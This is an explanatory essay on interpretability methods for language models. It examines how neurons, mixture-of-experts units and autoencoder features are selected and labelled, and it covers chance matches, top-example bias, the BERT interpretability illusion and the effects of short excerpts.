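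Entropy alone would also select neurons that are almost never active. A neuron that is active on one French token out of 700 million has a LAPE of exactly 0. Tang and colleagues therefore required each neuron to be active on a minimum share of tokens in at least one language, set at 51.5% in the same model. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a minimum to exclude inactive neurons, but selects the 5% of neurons with the lowest entropy instead of 1%. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies the measure to programming languages, with minimums of 53.1% and 55.4% in two models. Such high minimums suit properties of a whole text, such as its language, but would exclude a unit for American states, which few tokens mention.

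A neuron that is active in only one of the languages tested may still be responding to something associated with that language, such as its alphabet, rather than the language itself. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which uses LAPE on both neurons and autoencoder features, raises this possibility in its title.

### Monet's rule for domains

Park and colleagues used a simpler rule. They sorted the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, into 14 domains and measured how much routing probability each expert received in each domain. An expert belongs to a domain if

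highest domain probability ≥ 2 × second-highest domain probability

Monet's 1.4-billion-parameter model has six groups of 262,144 experts, or 1,572,864 in total. The rule assigned 497,857 of them (32%) to a category, and the rest are generalists. History received the most experts, 118,407 (7.5%), and "Other" received the fewest, 11,045. Biology received 39,551 (2.5%).

The rule can accept a barely specialized expert and reject a more specialized one. Suppose an expert has a routing probability of 2% on biology and 1% on each of the 13 other domains. It passes as a biology expert, but if the domains were equally large, only 2/15, or 13%, of its routing weight would fall on biology. Its entropy across the domains would be 2.62, close to the maximum of ln 14 ≈ 2.64, so a measure like LAPE would rank it among the least specific experts. An expert that is equally active on biology and health,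 and inactive on all other domains, fails the rule.

The result also depends on how finely the domains are divided. Park and colleagues merged 57 subjects into 14 domains. An expert that responds equally to high-school and college biology counts as a biology expert after the merger but would have counted as a generalist before it.

The unequal size of the domains is another problem. "Other" has 2,343 questions and engineering only 145. Park and colleagues don't specify how they combined the scores within a domain. Adding them up should have favoured "Other", but it received the fewest experts, so they probably took averages. Then one activation in engineering counts 2,343/145 ≈ 16 times as much as one in "Other". Suppose an expert is active once in engineering and eight times in "Other", always with the same score. Its average is 1/145 = 0.0069 of that score in engineering and 8/2,343 = 0.0034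 in "Other", so it counts as an engineering expert although eight of its nine activations were in "Other".

The rule also has no minimum activity. An expert that is active on a single question always passes, because any positive number is at least twice zero. The number of experts that passed for such reasons is unknown. Engineering received 24,183 experts, fewer than the average of 35,561 per domain, so its small size doesn't seem to have inflated its count much. The large number for history may have a different cause. Many history questions in MMLU quote old documents, and some of the history experts may respond to the style of those documents.

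Some of the examples that Park and colleagues printed under domain names also fit poorly. One "Biology" list is about plants and animals, but another contains "tortured", "tortilla" and "lip couture" alongside "tortoise". A "Math" expert is most active on the last word of "Bureau of Labor Statistics", and an "Economics" expert responds to "Obama" and to words beginning with "Ins", including "Inspector Morse". The rule compares an expert's activity only across exam questions. If the word "statistics" is most common in mathematics questions, a unit that responds to it will look mathematical by this rule, regardless of what it responds to in web text.

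### The same rule in other models

Park and colleagues applied the rule to Monet's sister model for code, comparing six programming languages. The rule assigned 175,082 experts to JavaScript, more than twice as many as to any other language, and 48,621 to Lua, the fewest. Because the training data covered about 86 languages, the rule could label an expert that is used mainly for one of the other 80 or so as an expert on whichever of the six is most similar.

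In OLMoE, a conventional mixture-of-experts model, no expert satisfied the rule for any domain because the routing scores were spread too evenly. For their comparison, Park and colleagues therefore chose the expert that most often ranked first in each domain. This method always selects an expert, even one that is only slightly specialized in the domain, so the "biology experts" of the two models were chosen by different standards.

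The rule's results for an ordinary dense model are harder to interpret. On average, 6% of its neurons counted as specialised in each domain, compared with 2.2% of Monet's experts. If the same rule applied, each neuron could belong to only one domain, so about 84% of all neurons were specialised in some domain. Park and colleagues take this high share as a possible sign of entangled concepts, but they also attribute OLMoE's lack of specialised experts to polysemantic experts. If both very high and very low counts indicate mixed concepts, the count alone can't show that a model's units are monosemantic. A ratio is also a poor measure for neurons whose average activations can be close to zero. An average of 0.002 is twice 0.001, but both may be too small to affect the model's output much.

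### Monet's rule for toxicity

Toxicity comes in degrees, so Park and colleagues used a correlation instead. If xᵢ is an expert's routing score on item i and yᵢ is the item's toxicity score, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1. They made separate selections for two collections of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, and tried three thresholds. The square of r gives the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for.

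| Correlation above | Share of experts selected, RealToxicityPrompts | Share of experts selected, ToxiGen | Variation accounted for at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 5.4% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 14.4% | 15.0% | 0.25% |

At the lowest threshold, about 226,000 experts count as toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, many of them only very weakly related to toxicity. Even strong correlations can be misleading. Park and colleagues show four experts with correlations between 0.32 and 0.35. One responds to "idiot" and another to censored swear words such as "sh*t". A third responds to "damn", mostly in friendly remarks such as "feels so damn good". The fourth's top examples are about preventing diseases with herbs and supplements, and none is offensive, yet its correlation of 0.34 is higher than that of the expert for censored swear words. Park and colleagues call their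 selection criteria "basic and minimal".

### Good matches by chance

Searching a large number of units produces impressive matches even if no unit has anything to do with the concept. If a unit randomly ranks ten texts with the concept and ten without it, it has one chance in 184,756 of putting all ten concept texts on top, because there are that many ways to choose ten texts out of twenty. If all 1,572,864 of Monet's experts ranked the texts at random, we would expect about 8.5 of them to separate the two groups perfectly.

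With more texts, perfect matches by chance become practically impossible, but the best unit's score still overstates how well it matches the concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* uses a common measure, the AUC, which is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. An unrelated unit has an expected AUC of 0.5. With 100 texts of each kind, its AUC varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the best of 1,572,864 unrelated units would typically reach about 0.70. With 1,000 texts of each kind, the best would still reach about 0.56.

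A held-out split guards against this. The researcher chooses the unit on one part of the texts and measures its performance on the rest, which must play no part in the choice. Units that scored well by luck fall back to about 0.5 on the held-out texts, while real detectors keep most of their score. Gurnee and colleagues tested their probes on held-out texts but used the same results to choose which layer to report, which reintroduces a small search over at most 32 layers. Park and colleagues describe no separation between the questions used to choose Monet's domain experts and those used to measure the effect of deleting them.

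Some experts could also pass the toxicity thresholds by chance. If the correlations came from 1,200 independent items (the number of prompts in the RealToxicityPrompts evaluation), their standard deviation for unrelated experts would be about 0.03. About 4% of unrelated experts would then exceed 0.05. In the reported results, 14.4% of experts did, so a substantial minority of those selected could be false matches. Only about one in 3,800 unrelated experts would exceed 0.1, so chance would explain very few of the experts selected at that threshold. These estimates are rough because they treat the scores as normally distributed, while many experts are rarely active. An expert active on just one of n items has a correlation of z/√(n − 1), where z is the number of standard deviations by which that item's toxicity exceeds the average. With 1,200 items, a single activation on an item with z = 2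 gives a correlation of 0.058, which is enough to pass the 0.05 threshold.

Another safeguard is to correct for the number of comparisons. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, did this for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables rather than text. They searched its 2,304 neurons for matches with medical diagnosis codes in emergency-department records. For each pair, they computed the mutual information and the share p of neurons that had at least as much of it for the same code. Two scores followed:

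surprisal = −log p

selectivity = surprisal for this code / sum of the neuron's surprisals for all codes

A neuron has high surprisal for a code if it is among the best neurons for that code, and high selectivity if it is among the best for few other codes. For N neurons and C codes, Knauer and Rodner multiplied the smaller of the two scores' p-values by 2NC, the number of tests. The top neuron for a code has a surprisal p-value of 1/N, which becomes 2C after the correction. This is always above the 0.05 threshold, so a neuron-code pair can be significant only through its selectivity. In two of their four prediction tasks, no pair was significant.

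### Why the best unit may have another main role

The two scores can diverge widely. In the best pair from one of those two tasks, the neuron had more mutual information with transport accidents than any other neuron in the model, but its selectivity was only 0.30, meaning that most of its surprisal belonged to other diagnoses.

A neuron chosen because it separates texts containing a concept from comparison texts may also respond to unrelated text. Testing on a held-out split doesn't reveal this problem, because the held-out texts contain the same kinds of comparison as the rest. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to two-word phrases such as "prime factors", using comparison texts that contained only one of the two words. Many single neurons separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly, but on a much wider sample they were also active on a huge variety of unrelated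 phrases. The search had only tested whether a neuron distinguished a phrase from its individual words.

A unit's score also depends on the share of concept texts in the test. Suppose a unit is active on 95% of the tokens in titles and on 1% of all others. If titles make up a quarter of the test tokens, 97% of the unit's activity is on titles and its F1 is 0.96. If titles make up 1% of ordinary text, only 49% of its activity is on titles. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity. The rest was on section headings, so a broader label would have suited the neuron better.

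The choice of comparison texts can change the label. A neuron for people's names could be mislabeled as one for politicians if politicians' names are compared with random words, and so could a neuron for anything political if they are compared only with other people's names. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to the names of athletes in particular sports, and later computed each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary. Most of the neurons responded to their sport in general, and the one for ice hockey players seemed to be a neuron for Canada.

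Experts in conventional models are even more likely to have other roles, since there are fewer of them and each handles more of the text. In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) recorded the routing of DeepSeek-R1 while it worked on a simulated science problem. They found the experts the router most often selected for "Wait" and "hypothesis", two words associated with reasoning. The tokens most associated with these experts included "reactor", "microscope" and "frequency", which come from the problem's setting. An expert chosen because the router often selects it for "Wait" could therefore be labeled a reasoning expert, even though the tokens most associated with it suggest a laboratory.

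### Picked and random displays

Researchers usually make a further selection when they publish, choosing which units to show. A figure has room for only a few, and clear examples explain the idea better. The eight lists in Monet's main figure come from several models with more than a million experts each, and all eight have a recognisable theme. The less tidy lists under domain names are in an appendix.

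A list of hand-picked units can show that some units have a clear theme, but not how common such units are. A random sample can be used to estimate that. If eight randomly chosen experts all had a clear theme, one could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 69% of all experts do, since 0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05. If the eight were hand-picked, one could conclude only that those eight do.

*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), which mainly studies image models, comes closer to choosing its examples at random. It shows the first few experts by number rather than the most appealing ones, and for each it shows a random selection of the images on which the expert's weight was at least 0.5. In a layer with 32 experts, expert 1 processed alligators, limousines and a quilt. In a layer with 256, most of the experts shown processed only one kind of image. A figure of hand-picked experts would probably have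 left out the mixed expert, which makes the comparison between the two layers informative.

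## What is missed when only the strongest examples are read?

Researchers choose both which units to show and which texts to show for each unit. They usually take the highest-ranked texts from a single collection. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that these texts can suggest a clear label that texts from another collection contradict.

### The BERT interpretability illusion

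BERT is a language model that produces a vector for every token of a sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the last layer's vector for a marker token at the start, a vector researchers often use as a summary of the whole sentence. They call each of its 768 coordinates a neuron. These coordinates are part of the layer's output, whereas "neuron" usually means a unit in the hidden layer inside a feed-forward block.

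"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" ran the unmodified model on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random part of Wikipedia, and online novels. On Quora, the sentences that most strongly activate coordinate 221 are questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering dataset, they describe events on particular dates, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they describe a character pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each of these three lists suggests a different, unrelated label for the same coordinate.

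To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Of these sets, 25 held the top sentences for randomly chosen coordinates, 33 held the top sentences for random directions (mixtures of all the coordinates), and 29 held random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were top examples or random ones.

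| Ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on one coordinate | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Highest on a random direction | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

Across the four collections, each coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. These counts covered only five to eight coordinates per collection, but the difference between top and random sentences is large. Random directions produced patterns as often as single coordinates did, much as Szegedy and colleagues had found in image networks. A coherent list of top sentences is therefore weak evidence for a label.

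### Three explanations for the illusion

Bolukbasi and colleagues' first explanation is that each collection covers only a narrow slice of language. A simple classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy, using only the vectors. The strongest examples in two collections therefore come from different regions of the model's vector space, and they often differ in strength too. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten values for the same coordinate in two collections, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top example from one collection was weaker than every top example from the other.

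They also point out that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences at one extreme of a coordinate are therefore often close neighbours and share a subject, even if the coordinate does not represent that subject. To test this, they compared the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from each of those sentences to its nearest neighbours. The overlap was greater for lists with a pattern (0.026) than for lists without one (0.010), although both values are low. Some unusual sentences also appeared in many lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 coordinates, and the most outlying 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. The illusion remained after they removed these outliers.

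The remaining explanation is that people see patterns too readily. One annotator found 40 patterns in 25 lists, while another found 23 in 40.

The coordinates did carry some stable information. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided all the sentences in each collection into five equal groups, from lowest to highest activation, and counted how often 915 common words appeared in each group. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23 to 30% of coordinate-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For 1.9% of pairs, the trend was steady in all four collections, which would happen by chance for about one pair in 13 million. Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that the top ten sentences alone would rarely reveal these trends, because each sentence involves many concepts and each coordinate may be related to several.

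It is uncertain how much of the illusion carries over to neurons inside feed-forward blocks. A non-linear function acts on each of those neurons separately, which makes the model more likely to use them individually.

Later studies have reduced the first problem by using larger text collections, but even a very large collection doesn't contain a unit's true maximum. Tigges and colleagues used a corpus of ten billion tokens, and their AI agents could still write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in it. The choice of collection also matters for Monet. Park and colleagues used exam questions to assign one expert to mathematics, but the top entry in that expert's list of strongest examples is "Bureau of Labor Statistics".

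### Ten examples from 5,000

A varied text collection doesn't make the top ten representative of the unit's activity in that collection. Suppose a unit is active on 5,000 tokens, with activations up to 10, and a researcher checks whether each token belongs to the name of an American state:

| Activation | Active tokens | In a state's name | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| 6 to 8 | 160 | 144 | 90% |
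| 4 to 6 | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| 2 to 4 | 1,300 | 390 | 30% |
| 0 to 2 | 3,000 | 300 | 10% |
| All | 5,000 | 1,174 | 23% |

The label "U.S. States" fits all ten of the strongest examples but fewer than a quarter of the tokens on which the unit is active. If ten randomly chosen active tokens had all been states, the researcher could have concluded with 95% confidence that at least 74% of the active tokens were states. The top ten don't support that conclusion because they are the strongest 0.2% of the unit's activations. Searching more text makes the top ten less representative. In a sample ten times as large, the unit would be active on about 50,000 tokens, and the top ten would be the strongest 0.02%.

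Random sampling, by contrast, rarely includes strong activations. Twenty random active tokens would have only a 15% chance of including one from the top row of the table. They could also miss a rare second meaning. If 2% of a unit's active tokens had that meaning, twenty random examples would have about a one-in-three chance of including any of them, and a 95% chance would require 149 examples. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that is mainly about Colorado but has a rare additional role related to tornadoes.

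Monet's "U.S. States" list for expert 73,329 begins at a routing score of 81.43%, whereas the highest-scoring expert in a head typically scores about 25%, judging by the model's ambiguity loss. A reader who sees only the strongest examples therefore learns little about the texts on which this expert has a more ordinary score. Those texts might also be about states, or about addresses, newspapers or something else.

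### Sampling across the range of activations

Bricken and colleagues addressed this problem in 2023, after concluding that their own earlier work had relied too heavily on top examples. They divided the range between zero and each unit's maximum into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. An annotator who didn't know whether a unit was a neuron or an autoencoder feature formed a hypothesis about it, then scored how well the hypothesis fitted each interval. The annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 units. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the annotator couldn't form any hypothesis.

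Text from the stronger activation intervals fitted the hypotheses better than text from the weaker ones. For the Arabic-script feature, 98% of tokens with an activation above 5 were in Arabic script, compared with only 25% of tokens on which the feature was barely active. That 25% is still about 190 times the share of Arabic script in the training text. A weak activation therefore makes Arabic script much more likely, but it is not enough to conclude that a particular token is in that script.

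Weakly activating examples can fail to fit a feature's label for more than one reason. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned direction may be at a slight angle to the ideal one, which would make the feature behave inconsistently, mostly at low activations. The test of what fits the label can also be wrong. For a feature that responds to DNA sequences, they used a rule that recognised only unbroken strings of the letters A, C, G and T. In all but two of the displayed cases where the feature and the rule disagreed, the feature had correctly responded to DNA that the rule missed, such as a sequence with spaces between groups of letters.

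Relying on top examples can also hide which units are involved in a concept. Bricken and colleagues searched the top 20 examples for each of the model's neurons for Arabic script and found one example, for one neuron. The neuron whose activity correlated best with the Arabic feature responded to a mixture of languages other than English, and Arabic was only a small part of that mixture. Someone who read only the top examples would think the neurons have almost nothing to do with Arabic.

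### Labels written from different samples

In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested whether the choice of examples changes the quality of labels written by a language model. The explainer, Llama 3 70B, labelled features of autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and on Llama models. It received one of four kinds of sample:

- the 10, 20 or 40 strongest examples
- 20 or 40 examples drawn from the strongest 200
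- 10, 20 or 40 examples drawn at random from all those on which the feature was active
- 20 from the strongest 200 and 20 from the whole range

EleutherAI then measured how well a language model could use each label to recognise other texts that activated the feature. It took equal numbers of these texts from each tenth of the feature's activations, from weakest to strongest.

Labels written only from the strongest examples were too narrow and performed worse than labels written from examples across the whole range of activation strengths. For example, if a feature is active on "stop" after either "don't" or "won't", but the strongest examples all contain "don't", the explainer will probably leave "won't" out of the label. Weak activations were harder to predict than strong ones, especially for autoencoders with fewer features.

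This comparison favoured labels based on the whole range of activations, because the test examples came from the whole range too. EleutherAI acknowledges that using the same range for labelling and testing should raise the scores. A test restricted to strong activations might have favoured labels based on the strongest examples. The experiment supports using random samples to predict all of a feature's activity, but it doesn't show whether the weakest tenth deserves as much attention as the strongest.

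EleutherAI's tenths each contain the same number of examples, whereas Bricken and colleagues' intervals each span the same range of activation values. For the unit with 5,000 active tokens, the weakest six tenths would all have activations below 2, and most of the strongest tenth would be between 4 and 6. With equal-width intervals, the few tokens above 8 would make up about a fifth of the examples read, so the same unit could seem to fit a single concept much more consistently.

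### Negative activations

A list sorted from the highest value down can miss strong activations altogether if the unit's activation can be negative. A neuron with a ReLU never has a negative activation, but many recent models use neurons with two input vectors, g and u:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU(z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. The first factor, SiLU(g · x), therefore acts as a gate, while the second, u · x, can have either sign. If g · x = 4 and u · x = −3, the activation is 3.93 × (−3) = −11.8. The neuron then subtracts its output vector as strongly as it would add it at +11.8. A list of the highest activations would leave this token out, even though the neuron has a large effect on it.

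Shone and Dunlap report that the gate of a Llama neuron that promotes the word "John" is open only when the neuron's activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by adding the reverse of its output vector. The gate is closed on the texts with the highest activations, so a list of those texts misses the ones on which the neuron promotes "John". Monet's lists don't have this problem, because softmax routing scores can't be negative.

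Cammarata treats the two signs of each neuron separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand another 2 to 4% or so.

The estimate would be lower for whole neurons, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two poles with one main job each. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main job, 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, but many of those neurons could still have two jobs in total.

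### The standard view and the studies of 2026

Cammarata's estimate is far from the standard view that most neurons respond to a mixture of concepts. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the history of the idea, a 2020 study of a small language model found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron. Cammarata recalls that a project he had started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

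He attributes the change to better tools and newer models, but how he defines a neuron's job also matters. His Titanic neuron responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and his Trump neuron responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. He counts these responses as extensions of the same job. An annotator who tested the label "the Titanic" at every activation level would count the steam engines as errors.

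Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Among the neurons he examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered strong activations, but these samples were small. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the whole essay little more than a hunch.

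Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still be active on many unrelated texts. It has only one output vector, which its activation scales and sometimes reverses, so very different texts can receive the same contribution. Shone and Dunlap list the BERT result among the reasons researchers turned away from neurons, and their own result doesn't refute it. Someone who labelled the "John" neuron from texts about password cracking would still not predict that it is active on texts about the Gospels.

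Readers need to look beyond the top examples for autoencoder features as well as for neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values performed as well as fully trained ones on all the standard measures. High scores on those measures therefore don't establish that an autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses.

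### When strong activations are enough

The main argument for reading top examples is that a unit affects the model most when it is most active. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, a feature's effect on next-token scores is nearly proportional to its activation. They expect strong activations to matter more in deeper models too, but acknowledge that their argument isn't conclusive, because later layers can transform the effect.

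Even if effects are proportional to activations, many weak activations can add up to more than a few strong ones. In the example with 5,000 active tokens, using the middle of each range as the activation gives a total of 40 × 9 = 360 for the top row and 3,000 × 1 = 3,000 for the bottom row. State names account for 40% of the total activation in the table, compared with 23% of the tokens and all of the top ten. Bricken and colleagues also weighted tokens by activation for the Arabic feature and found that most of the total came from Arabic script. By this measure, the label describes most of that feature's activity, but this may not be true of every unit.

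Tigges and colleagues tested how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, though inneratom-ai points out that the experiment did not alter a shared expert that runs on every token. For the same increase in loss, the share of neurons that inneratom-ai had to keep varied widely across 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, compared with 7.8% in Tigges and colleagues' experiment. Weaker activations therefore matter considerably more in some models than in others.

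These experiments rank the neurons on each token, whereas a list of top examples ranks the tokens for one neuron. A neuron with generally large activations could therefore be among the strongest on a token even when its activation is middling for that neuron. A neuron with generally small activations could be set to zero even at its own maximum.

Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their own activations and below the 3rd. This supports concentrating on strong activations of both signs, but the top 3% contains far more than the ten strongest examples. If a neuron runs on a million tokens, 30,000 of them are above the 97th percentile. A random sample of those would be a better basis for a label than the ten highest, because it would represent the range in which the neuron has most of its influence.

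Top examples can also be good enough for choosing a neuron to use as a detector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons using their top-activating passages, automatically written descriptions and readings of their output vectors. These neurons mostly detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

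A detector can ignore weak activations with a threshold. In the example with 5,000 active tokens, a threshold of 6 would leave 200 tokens, of which 184 (92%) are in state names. "U.S. States" would be a fairly accurate description of what the detector flags, but the detector would miss 990 of the 1,174 state-name tokens on which the unit is active.

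## What does a short, cut-off excerpt hide?

An excerpt can mislead because it is short, whichever part of a unit's activity it comes from. Monet's lists show only a few words on each side of the highlighted token, and several labels look less certain when you read the rows individually.

### Monet's lists, row by row

Expert 48,936 is labelled "Bay Areas", but seven of its ten highlighted tokens are "Water", from the names of four public agencies: the San Diego County Water Authority, the South Florida Water Management District, El Paso Water and the Portland Water Bureau. El Paso is in the desert of west Texas, hundreds of miles from the sea. The other three tokens are "Bay" in "Bay Area", so none of the ten refers to a bay itself.

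Six of the ten rows listed for "Chemical Compounds" (expert 147,040) contain chemical formulas, such as SO2 and CCl4. Two more mention "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which seem to be nutritional products. Another mentions R3 and R4, placeholders for parts of a molecule, and the last is about the thyroid hormones T3 and T4. The hormones are chemical compounds, but their short names are not formulas. In nine of the rows, a number comes right after the highlighted token, so "a symbol before a number" fits about as well as the published label.

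"Electromagnetism" (expert 81,396) has nine rows. Five highlight "well" in Maxwell, three highlight "stein" in Einstein, and one highlights the "s" in "Maxwell's". None highlights a word such as "magnet" or "current". In their text, Park and colleagues describe this expert as responding to physicists in that field, which fits the rows better than the label does.

The code model's "String Data Type" list (expert 52,338) also has nine rows. Five of them highlight a character in a regular expression, which is a text-search pattern such as "a-zA-Z". Another highlights an ampersand in a line about an analogue clock, which has no obvious connection with strings.

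"Bayesian" (expert 54,136) and "U.S. States" (expert 73,329) are better labels because they fit every row in their lists. But all or most rows in each of these six lists also fit a different label. The table gives one alternative label for each list, with short texts that fit only one of the two labels.

| Published label | Rival label | Fits only the published label | Fits only the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
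| Bay Areas | Names of regions and regional agencies | "They bought a house near the bay" | "Denver Water raised its rates" |
| Chemical Compounds | A symbol before a number | "a solution of NaCl" | "the A1 motorway" |
| Electromagnetism | Names of physicists | "The moving magnet induces a current" | "Heisenberg wrote to Bohr" |
| String Data Type | Regular expressions | name = "Alice" | /[0-9]+/ in JavaScript, which is a pattern but not a string |
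| Bayesian | "Bay" outside place names | "The posterior depends on the prior" | "a film by Michael Bay" |
| U.S. States | Place names that complete an address | "Ohio lawmakers voted" | "Toronto, Ontario" |

If expert 48,936 were active on "Water" in the Denver sentence and inactive on "bay" in the house sentence, the rival label would fit better. A real test would need many such sentences, but even a few would be more informative than ten more rows about water agencies.

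### Fragments of words

The highlighted token is often only part of a word. All eight rows under "Cartilage" highlight "age", which also ends "village" and "package". One row under "U.S. States" highlights the letter O in "COLORADO", and the top row under "Chemical Compounds" highlights the O in HClO. The letter O alone doesn't identify a state or an acid, so the scores in these rows must depend on earlier text.

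The earlier text reaches the router through attention in the preceding layers, but the excerpt doesn't show how much of it mattered. The fragment before "age" might be enough, in which case the expert responds to the word "cartilage". If the expert depends on a passage about joints, it might also respond to "tendon". Either would produce the same eight rows.

Fragments can also mislead the language models that write labels. *The Expert Strikes Back* describes an expert in OLMoE that is active on tokens that follow word beginnings such as "up", "off" and "we". Its examples included "upholstered", "Offenbach" and "Wehrmacht". Many of these words were names or technical terms, so the labelling model labelled the expert as responding to the later parts of such words. The label had an F1 of only 0.38 on other examples.

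Another OLMoE expert is active on the beginnings of many words and strings, such as the "j" of "jungle" and the "An" of "Answers". But in 11 of the 20 examples the explainer received, the token was the "i" in "i.e.", and the explainer wrote a label about abbreviations. Using this label on new examples, the scorer had no false positives but found only 30% of the examples on which the expert was active.

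### Text the model had not reached

Monet, like most models that generate text, processes text from left to right. A token's vector can contain information from earlier tokens but not from later ones, so the text after a highlighted token cannot have affected its score. BERT, by contrast, uses the text on both sides. Readers of an excerpt also see both sides, so they can easily mistake later words for the cause of a token's score in Monet.

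One of Park and colleagues' main arguments is that experts rely on context and not only on vocabulary. Their evidence is that experts 48,936 and 54,136 both respond to "Bay", one in "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian". The order of processing strengthens the argument, because the model computes the score for "Bay" before it reaches "Area" or "esian", so something earlier must account for the difference. The excerpt "order statistics, and Bayesian" includes the likely cue, "order statistics", but in "We develop a Bayesian" the cue is either outside the excerpt or as slight as the words "develop a".

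Some apparent mistakes also make more sense when the reader ignores the text after the highlighted token. Park and colleagues label expert 3,400 "Idiot", but two of its 18 rows highlight "id" in "idolatries" and "idolatrous". One excerpt reads "her base idolatries". An insult is still plausible after "her base id", so the expert may be responding to a predicted "idiot". Similarly, when the model processes "tort" in "tortilla", the word could still turn out to be "tortoise".

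The top row under "Chemical Compounds" is the only one in which no number follows the symbol. It reads "loric acid (HClO)", which is missing the start of the acid's name. Chloric acid is HClO3 and perchloric acid is HClO4, so a number was likely after the O. All ten rows therefore fit the label "a symbol after which a number is likely", but only nine fit "a symbol before a number".

The later text can still suggest what an expert does, because an expert that is active on a token may help to predict the next one. In nine of the ten "Bay Areas" rows, the next word continues a name ("Authority", "Management", "Bureau" or "Area"), and the expert might help to predict such words. However, the writer of the text chose those words, and the model may have predicted something else.

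### How much text is enough?

Excerpt lengths vary widely across studies and websites. *The Expert Strikes Back* uses sequences of 32 tokens, while the Neuronpedia page for a Llama feature lists a prompt length of 128 tokens. Such a length can refer to either the text the model processes or the part a reader sees, and limiting what the model processes has different consequences from limiting what the reader sees.

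If a model processes only 32 tokens at a time, each token has on average 15.5 earlier tokens that could affect it. With 128 tokens, the average is 63.5. The reader can see everything the model processed in these short sequences, but a unit that depends on more distant text may never be active. If the model instead processes a long document and the reader sees only part of it, the unit can be active because of text outside the excerpt.

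An OLMoE expert for role-playing games illustrates the second problem. It is most active on common words such as "and" and "into" in texts about games. One of its 32-token examples mentions a guild (a group of players), and the next sentence contains the phrase "when we go into one of the cities". An excerpt of Monet's length around "into" would include only this phrase, so a reader might conclude that the expert responds to travel or prepositions.

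A missing word can even reverse the meaning. Three rows in Monet's "Disease" list contain the end of a phrase about products that "prevent any disease". The rows probably come from a disclaimer that American sellers of dietary supplements commonly print, which says the product is *not* intended to prevent any disease, but the excerpts leave out the "not".

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a study mainly from EleutherAI, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran the model on 256 tokens at a time and showed the explainer 32 of them. This hid up to 224 tokens that could have influenced a feature. Varying the excerpt length did not significantly change the labels' scores.

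This result suggests that 32 tokens are enough for most features, but it is weaker evidence about features that depend on distant text. The comparison used median scores, which a small group of such features would hardly affect. A scorer given only a short excerpt also can't detect when a label leaves out something earlier in the text. Paulo and colleagues expect their method to describe these features poorly and leave the problem for future work.

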